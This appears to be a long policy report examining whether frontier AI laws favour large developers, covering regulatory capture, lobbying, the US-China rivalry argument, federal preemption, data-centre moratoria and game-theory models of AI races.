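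Small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, rather than because of the fixed costs usually blamed. Customers may have seen a large supplier as less of a legal risk. Similarly, a hospital that is legally responsible for how it uses AI may prefer to buy a model from Google rather than a start-up, even if the start-up complies with every rule. Duties on AI users alone could therefore concentrate the market for models.

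### Who pays under the frontier laws

Laws aimed at frontier developers exempt small firms to avoid favouring the largest developers. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a compute threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither law is meant to apply to small developers, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

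The exemption is not quite complete, because SB 53 requires any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. But a training run large enough to fall under the law costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, and a company that can pay for one can afford to file a report. The law also sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. If California builds it, the cluster would make entry slightly easier.

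Compute costs are a much higher barrier to entry than compliance costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures that show the cost of a frontier model's final training run growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and it puts 2026 training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. At that rate, if a frontier run costs $300 million today, one in two months would cost about $370 million. That increase is as large as the $70 million compliance bill for a whole year.

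The extra cost could still do harm. When only a handful of companies could ever afford to reach the frontier, losing one of them matters more than losing one of thousands of app makers. But the fixed cost of publishing a few documents seems unlikely to stop a company from reaching the frontier.

A firm that outgrows the exemption is a harder case. Suppose a developer has revenue of $490 million and would have to pay the full $70 million a year once it passed $500 million. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, it would need to reach $630 million to be as well off as before. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would get there in about four months, so it would hardly limit its growth to avoid the law. A slow-growing one might stay below the threshold, as the French firms with 49 employees did, or look for a buyer. If compliance cost $2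 million, the developer would need only $4 million of extra revenue to cover it, and the problem would almost disappear. The duties a law imposes therefore matter more than exactly where it sets the threshold, and the annual outside audits that Illinois will require are likely to cost more than publishing a framework.

Some rules would be a serious problem for developers who publish their models' weights (parameters), however cheap the paperwork. These developers can test a model before release as well as anyone else, but once other people have downloaded it, they cannot monitor its use or take it back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers of open models may not even know what effects their models are having. A rule that required constant monitoring, or the ability to withdraw a model on demand, would therefore effectively ban open weights. Closed developers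 would lose some of their main competition, since the best open-weight models are only about half a year behind. This is probably the most serious way in which a frontier law might favour OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Governments can largely avoid it by concentrating duties on the period before release.

Exempting small companies protects new entrants but also leaves some dangerous work outside the rules. The California report warns against thresholds based on the size of the developer, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

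### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced policymakers. This is narrower than the common usage, in which the term often means any lobbying the speaker dislikes. Under the paper's definition, persuading a regulator to drop a useless test is lobbying but not capture, and a bad rule that officials came up with on their own isn't capture either.

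In the classic theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established firms ask for strict rules, such as licences, to keep competitors out. People who accuse AI companies of capture usually mean this. The modern definition also includes companies that get rules weakened or prevented. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were mostly worried about that. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. These are informed opinions about how companies seek influence, and they don't establish how often companies succeed.

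AI regulation looks vulnerable to industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI changes quickly, that a few companies hold most of the resources, and that those companies know far more about the technology than officials do. Policymakers who recognise how little they know naturally seek advice from people with a stake in the outcome.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that industry can overwhelm regulators with technical information through comments alone. The study examined the written comments that US agencies invite before they act. It collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did. Universities, governments and civil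 society groups cited significantly more research and law.

But companies have more private channels. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry-funded trip took a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Counting citations also misses a company's most valuable information, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing.

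Groups outside the AI industry might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, financial firms, media companies and many others. If these groups gained control of a central regulator, they could use it to keep AI out of their own markets, which would hurt the largest AI developers, among others.

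In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which companies and states pursue their own interests and respond to each other. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces the rule more strongly or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the result too costly can leave the market. A threat to leave carries more weight from a company with millions of local users than from a start-up, which gives large developers an extra advantage.

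Governments compete for investment and try to help their own companies. Lancieri and colleagues think that Mistral, a French developer, partly captured European regulators, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of GDPR. Mistral is much smaller than Google or OpenAI, so capture can also help a national challenger. Lancieri and colleagues also expect countries' AI rules to diverge, especially on computing infrastructure and training data. This could entrench large companies even if each rule were modest, because a developer selling in ten countries with different rules would have to pay the fixed costs of compliance ten times, which is easier for a large company.

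### What the companies have lobbied for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). These donors had different aims, since some companies favour more oversight, as POGO notes.

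Much of the industry's political effort has opposed regulation. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent money to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. The industry has also sought preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a series of defeats for the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. CCIA, a technology trade group, later asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,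 and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

If state rules protected the largest companies from competition, those companies would have a reason to defend the rules. Their opposition is therefore evidence against the classic theory of capture, at least for these rules. It isn't conclusive, because a company may oppose a rule that it expects to reduce its profits, even if the rule would hurt its smaller rivals more.

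Large companies sometimes ask for regulation. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea. FINRA answers to a government agency and enforces federal securities law, and Ramzanali and Lenhart doubt that an AI equivalent would work without similar backing. An industry body would also give the leading developers an opportunity to write standards around their own methods, which smaller rivals would have to copy.

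Companies and other opponents can also weaken a law they fail to stop. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold to meet objections, according to the California Assembly. Raising the threshold helped medium-sized developers, while dropping the audits helped the largest. Whether dropping the audits was regulatory capture depends on whether they would have served the public, which nobody had tested. But *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that Illinois later required independent audits in a law that passed with broad support.

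In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices leaked. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the bill had a $500 million revenue test, so it was not aimed at start-ups. Safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explained that outside evaluators would assess developers but could certify themselves, and that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model. The bill would also override state frontier laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did think it had good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company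 wanted, and that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

A weak federal law can be counterproductive in the strict sense if it also cancels stronger state laws, because it can leave the public less protected than if Congress had done nothing. If it only added duties, it would at worst be useless. The rival FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from adding certain duties. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would let state laws stand if they were more protective.

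## Whether rules move AI development elsewhere

A rule can also fail because the activity it covers moves elsewhere. A rival country might take the lead while American developers comply, a company might leave a market or withhold products from it, or developers might build their data centres in another state or country. Where the activity goes matters as well as how much of it moves, because displacement adds to total harm only if the new setting is more dangerous.

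### The rivalry argument

People who make the rivalry argument believe that AI will bring military and economic power to whichever country leads in it, and they see the United States and China as competing for that lead. They conclude that any rule that slows American developers helps China, even if no developer moves abroad, because Chinese developers will carry on.

Vice President JD Vance gave a version of this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In the passages Abiri quotes, he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. A month later, in advice to the US government on its AI plans, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could burden companies and undermine national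 security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government instead.

President Trump made a brief version of this argument in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't propose any. Trump and his allies regard the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

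How much a delay matters depends on what "winning" means. Losing even a few weeks could be disastrous if the first country to build some very powerful system gains a permanent advantage, but would hardly matter if countries will compete over AI for decades, as they have over computing.

The argument is also weaker against a rule that binds China too. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By February 2026 he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said something similar in January.

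### Attempts to override state laws

Rivalry with China has been one of the main arguments for preempting state AI laws. Supporters of a ten-year ban on these laws warned that the United States would lose the race without it, but the Senate rejected the ban in July 2025. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting a new version, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft with a three-year override. It would have covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

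Competition with China is a better argument for a single set of rules than for weak rules. Complying with fifty different state laws would take developers more time than complying with one federal law, but a strict federal law would remove the duplication as well as a lenient one. The duplication is also modest so far, because the frontier AI laws in California and New York have similar requirements, mainly a published safety framework and incident reports.

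Congress had not passed an override of state AI laws by the November 2026 elections. In late September, the only AI measure it seemed likely to pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The Democrats then made large gains, and some members of the new Congress want much stricter rules. But the president wants light regulation and could veto any bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though Congress could now agree on a federal standard.

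### Whether the American lead lasts

The most detailed reply to the rivalry argument is Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are racing, but argues that deregulation would make sense only if the speed it gains turns into a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and the lead brings more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

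The case against a lasting lead relies mainly on Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 24.3 points to 1.6.

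These figures are nearly two years old, and they probably made China look closer than it was. Once the best models get almost everything right on an exam, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder work. Estimates in months avoid this problem. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. That is an informed judgement, not a measurement, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

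Abiri is therefore right that China soon matches any particular American capability, but the United States has stayed ahead throughout. A lead can last for years even if rivals match each advance within months, because the leader keeps making new ones. If some future system turns out to be decisive, being six months ahead when it arrives could matter a great deal. Abiri concedes that a year's superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, but expects rivals to get the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. Some people who worry about China also want only to avoid falling behind, which doesn't require a lasting lead.

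The American lead in AI depends more on chips than on electricity. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States, according to Freedom Frequency, but has perhaps a seventh as much compute. Wang used to expect China to win in the long run but has become more doubtful, because the gap in compute is widening and China's own chips are at least a decade from matching the best American ones. American companies also earn more, and many Chinese researchers move to the United States for the salaries and the chips.

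Chinese developers make up some of the difference through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities independently. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an argument that China's progress therefore depends on America's. It compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who has to slow down when the boat does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of compute.

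The comparison is only partly accurate, because a skier can't overtake the boat but a Chinese developer with enough chips could overtake an American one. Chinese developers also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's for about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though Abiri notes that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

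Suppose the United States is 7.5 months ahead of China, and a rule slows American progress by 10% while China's pace stays the same. The lead then shrinks by 0.1 months every month, so China catches up in 75 months. If half of any American slowdown carries over to China through distillation, catching up takes 150 months.

| Slowdown in American progress | Years for China to catch up if its pace doesn't change | Years if half the slowdown carries over |
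|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 4.2 |

A single delay, such as a three-month wait for a licence, would use up 40% of the lead at once, but the lead would then stop shrinking unless later models had to wait longer still. Real progress isn't this steady, and as AI does more of the research, a small early slowdown could grow into a larger one. Even so, laws that require a published framework and a few incident reports probably slow development by much less than 5%. The rivalry argument is weak against such laws, but much stronger against a rule that would slow only American developers by a third or make them wait months for permission.

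### How much rules slow developers

Abiri points to finance and medicine to show that regulation need not slow companies down. Since the mid-2010s, Britain's financial regulator has run a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. Firms in the sandbox waited 40% less time for authorisation than firms using the normal process, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years.

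Both examples show that good regulation can be quicker than bad regulation. Neither compares a regulated industry with an unregulated one, and most of what frontier developers do is unregulated. The figure of 6.6 may also reflect which firms took part, since a firm that passes a regulator's tests was probably a better investment to begin with. Abiri cites a more careful study, in which Cornelli and colleagues found that sandbox firms raised 15% more. Abiri also gives the opposing example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

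Chinese developers also face AI rules, although people who make the rivalry argument often assume they don't. China has regulated parts of AI since December 2021, when its internet regulator issued rules on the algorithms that recommend content. Broader rules on generative AI, which covers systems that produce text or images, took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer these systems to the public must file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and make sure the output respects "core socialist values". Before finalising the 2023 rules, the regulator dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that everything a model produced be true.

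Under these rules, Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, had to wait about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot while regulators completed the assessment, according to work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that Abiri cites. Abiri uses the case to show that Chinese developers are regulated too. It is also some of the best evidence in the article that AI rules can slow a company down, since the delay was about as long as China's whole gap with the United States. But only the release was delayed, and Baidu could keep improving the model in the meantime. Most leading models later got through the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

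American rules would therefore not move the lead to a country with no rules. But China's rules mainly control what the public sees, and checking a model for politically unwelcome answers does little to show whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing is deliberately lenient in ways that may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. A shift towards China could still mean weaker oversight of catastrophic risks.

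Chinese officials say they want more oversight. Xi Jinping called for strong AI regulation at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, and in September China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for "a consensus-based global governance framework", according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. But officials can make such speeches without acting on them, and in the same month Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see even Amodei's call for a slowdown as part of an effort to contain China.

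### Whether leading makes a country safer

Abiri's remaining objection is that an unregulated race endangers everyone, and that being ahead of China is little protection. Deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term. Later it would help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it would produce systems that nobody controls.

Recent events support part of this argument. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that foreign actors, including some in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. It also described five cases of people using the models in ways that could help with biological weapons. America's enemies can therefore benefit from the AI race without winning it, by using American products.

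But a lead also helps with defence. The first country to have a model that is very good at finding software flaws can repair its own systems before anyone else has a comparable tool, and six months is long enough to repair many of them. Whether a rule improves security therefore depends on what it requires. Requiring better protection against model theft would preserve the American lead and reduce misuse. A rule that made defenders wait a long time to use a new model might leave a country less safe than having no rule, and so be counterproductive in the strict sense.

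### Companies that threaten to leave

A company can respond to a rule by moving its headquarters, staff or computing elsewhere, or by stopping sales where the rule applies. Companies often threaten to do so. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if its AI rules proved too demanding, but OpenAI is still there. In 2025 OpenAI told the British government that talent would gather wherever companies developed and trained their models. In a survey that Abiri cites, 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. However, the survey refers specifically to shortages of money and skilled staff, and founders who consider moving may not do so.

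Frontier developers would find it hard to move their operations abroad. A company can change its legal home fairly cheaply, but that does little good if its researchers and data centres stay behind. Researchers can move, though so far many have moved to the United States. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on American cloud companies for most of their compute, and existing data centres can't be moved, although a friendly government abroad could offer power and land for new ones. Anthropic warned in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas if they couldn't get enough energy at home, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Such a move would be more worrying than a new head office in London, but the warning was about electricity, which a safety law doesn't affect.

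Customers stay where they are when a developer moves, so a law that applies to everyone who sells in a market is much harder to escape than one that applies to everyone located there. GDPR works this way, and so does the EU's AI Act, which covers models sold in Europe wherever developers train them. If OpenAI moved to Dubai, it would have the same duties unless it gave up its European customers. A developer that earned a fifth of its $20 billion annual revenue in the EU would lose $4 billion a year in sales by leaving that market, about 57 times the $70 million compliance bill from the earlier example.

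A law that covers AI sold in Europe also binds Chinese companies that want to sell there, so it doesn't give foreign rivals an advantage in that market, though they may still gain one elsewhere. Such a law does little about models that developers use only internally, or about open weights that people download from a developer with no business in Europe.

Companies hold products back more often than they leave. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after the American launch, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for only four weeks.

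In each case, European users went without a product, at least for a while, but Google, Apple and OpenAI went on developing the same technology in the same places. A rule that leads companies to hold back products can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, but it is seldom counterproductive, because the delays move very little development elsewhere.

### Where developers build data centres

Data-centre construction is probably the easiest part of AI development to move, at least before work on a site begins. A cluster that trains models doesn't need to be near its users, and chips are easy to ship, so a developer can look for a place with spare power, cheap land and quick permits. Once a company has built the data centre and connected it to the grid, it has little reason to leave.

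Local restrictions on data centre construction have spread quickly in the United States. In March 2026, more than 100 communities had a moratorium (a temporary halt), according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had halted or banned new data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of over 530 local laws by August, but that includes laws that only restrict development.

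New York introduced the first statewide halt on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. It stops the state's environmental regulator from granting discretionary permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order has no fixed end date, though people usually call it a one-year halt. It lasts until the state finishes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

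The order has large gaps. It exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or certain research, and any project whose application the regulator had accepted as complete before 14 July. Projects that need only local permits can also go ahead. The order requires no changes at the more than 130 data centres already operating in New York. A developer could plan a site of 49 megawatts, much as some French firms stop at 49 employees, though that would be risky. The legislature has passed a bill with a limit of 20 megawatts, which Hochul hadn't signed when she issued the order. Hodgson Russ expects a veto by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*).

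Hochul's reasons concerned the effects of data centres on residents, and had little to do with what AI models might do. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", the governor said, and also mentioned water and noise, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. By May 2026 data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to New York's grid, and the order says that ordinary residents shouldn't pay for the upgrades.

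At least 14 other states had proposed similar limits by July, and Maine's failed by a single vote, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*. Oregon's governor has since asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which amounts to a moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. In October, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year halt in that state.

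There is little evidence about whether projects have moved as a result. The $130 billion in Zafar's headline refers to projects that stalled in a single quarter. A stalled project may move to another state, wait, shrink or be cancelled, and local opposition can stall a project without a moratorium. Foley & Lardner describe developers in New York as waiting to see what the final policy will be, and name none that left. Total computing capacity was still growing quickly in mid-2026, but that could be because developers built elsewhere or because the sites opening in 2026 already had their permits. Following individual projects after they stalled would provide better evidence.

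Even if many projects move, the effect on AI risk should be small as long as they stay in the United States, because a model trained in Ohio is no more dangerous than the same model trained in New York. Moving to a country with weaker security or a hostile government could increase the risk more. A data centre's effects on electricity bills, water use and noise would move with it, so New York could protect its own residents while leaving the country no better off. Whether that counts as success depends on whom the rule is meant to protect.

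A federal moratorium would stop developers from moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced one in March 2026, with the stated aim of slowing AI development until the law can catch up. The House version has nine cosponsors and would ban both new data centres and the expansion of existing ones, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The ban would last until Congress passed a broad AI law that protected safety, workers, electricity customers and the environment. That law would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, according to the bill's text as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, so the ban could last for years if Congress failed to agree. The bill has little chance while Trump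 is president, because he still supports data centres even as politicians in both parties withdraw their support.

Unlike New York's order, the federal bill tries to stop AI development from moving abroad. It would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment, so American developers could not ship their chips to the Persian Gulf and build there. The ban would probably be quite effective, because large data centres outside China depend heavily on American chips. But it would not slow the Chinese data centres that run on Huawei's chips, and while the bill's restrictions lasted, American developers could add computing capacity only in buildings they already had.

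## What models of an AI race say about rules

Arguments about rivalry rest on guesses about how developers would react to a rule and to each other. Nobody can run the AI race both with and without a rule, so economists and game theorists work out how self-interested developers would behave in a simplified race. The level of danger in such a model is an assumption, so we can't use the model to find out how dangerous AI is. We can use it to help work out how much danger there has to be before a rule helps, and which developers the rule has to bind.

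### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Two teams race through a fixed number of development steps. A team that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves at normal speed. A team that skips them pays nothing and moves s times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has won. The probability of disaster is p for a team that always skips precautions and p/2 for one that skips them half the time. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. The model puts 100 such teams in a population where they race in pairs and tend to copy teams that have earned more, so profitable strategies spread.

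In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything the teams earn along the way. Two safe teams each get half of it. Two unsafe teams also get half each, but they get it s times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p. Measured as earnings per unit of time, safety is better for the two teams together when

1 > s × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s

Each team's own interest is different, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, and count its winnings in half-prizes. A safe team gets 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets 2 against a safe rival and 1 against an unsafe one, again s times as fast and with probability 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads only when

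1 > 3s × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78, and a rule that requires precautions has very different effects on either side of them:

| Probability of disaster | Better for both teams | What spreads without a rule | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Makes the teams worse off |
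| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Makes the teams better off |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

A 30% chance of disaster could be worth taking in this model because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' own earnings. They also tried versions in which an unsafe team's disaster hurts its rival, which left the limits for a short race unchanged, but no version includes losses to people outside the race. If outsiders lost nine times as much as the developer in each disaster, the lower limit would fall from 0.33 to about 0.03, while the upper limit wouldn't move, because developers would ignore the extra damage. The finding that a rule can be harmful at low risk is therefore reasonable for a product that might fail and ruin its maker, but it hardly applies to a catastrophe that mostly hurts other people.

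Adding competitors widens the range in which a rule helps. With five teams, the lower limit stays at 0.33, but the upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

In a long race the prize is so distant that the income from each step matters more, and the conclusion partly reverses. In the main example, precautions use up half of a team's income, so two safe teams earn 1 each per step and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If nobody checks on the teams, the pair benefits from precautions only when p is above 0.5. But a team that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move does well whenever p is above 0.25, because an unsafe rival gains only a brief advantage before both are unsafe. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, teams can end up more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments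 should encourage risk-taking in that range.

That conclusion depends heavily on how much precautions cost. If they used up a tenth of a team's income instead of half, safety would be worthwhile for any p above 0.1. Frontier developers also don't fit either kind of race exactly, because they already earn tens of billions of dollars a year while competing for a prize they expect to be much larger.

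### Agreements that developers can refuse

A regulator using these results would need to know p and s while the technology was still new and there was little evidence. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that would work without this knowledge. Penalising all unsafe work could suppress it even where the risk was low and both teams gained from speed. They therefore let two teams agree in advance to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If one team then breaks it, its partner or an outside institution slows that team down. A team that refuses to sign can skip precautions without penalty.

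When risk is low, the teams that prosper in this version refuse to sign and race openly. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams sign, keep their word and punish partners who don't. At high risk, teams work safely without an agreement. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares voluntary commitments with penalties for everyone. Both greatly reduce unsafe work at intermediate risk, but voluntary commitments don't suppress useful risk-taking when risk is low.

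A team gains no head start by refusing to sign, because teams willing to sign also skip precautions when their rival refuses. This threat discourages refusal, but it would be alarming in a race with catastrophic risks, since each refusal produces two unsafe developers instead of one. Developers would also refuse whenever the risk to themselves was low, even if the risk to the public was high. And the scheme needs effective punishment. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, teams that sign and then break their word can survive.

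### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a similar race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner, or both players in a tie, could then lose everything. This risk grew with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

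In a race of average length, two players who always chose safely would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafely would average about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Yet people made unsafe choices about as often at 90% as at 60%. A separate measure of their willingness to take risks didn't predict how they played.

Players did respond to their rival's last move, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one, according to the most detailed analysis. The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence on that is weaker. Players who were ahead chose unsafely less often, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han also turned to these analyses after the tests they had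 planned in advance found nothing.

They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as the risk each developer takes. The experiment can't test this directly, because every pair played under the same rules and none faced less competition. But players responded to their rival's last move, which suggests that a common rule could help by assuring each developer that the others are being careful.

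Language models play the race in much less varied ways than people do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. Each model mostly repeated a few patterns of play, while people used every pattern the study identified. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafely 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83% (one of Google's Gemini models), with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

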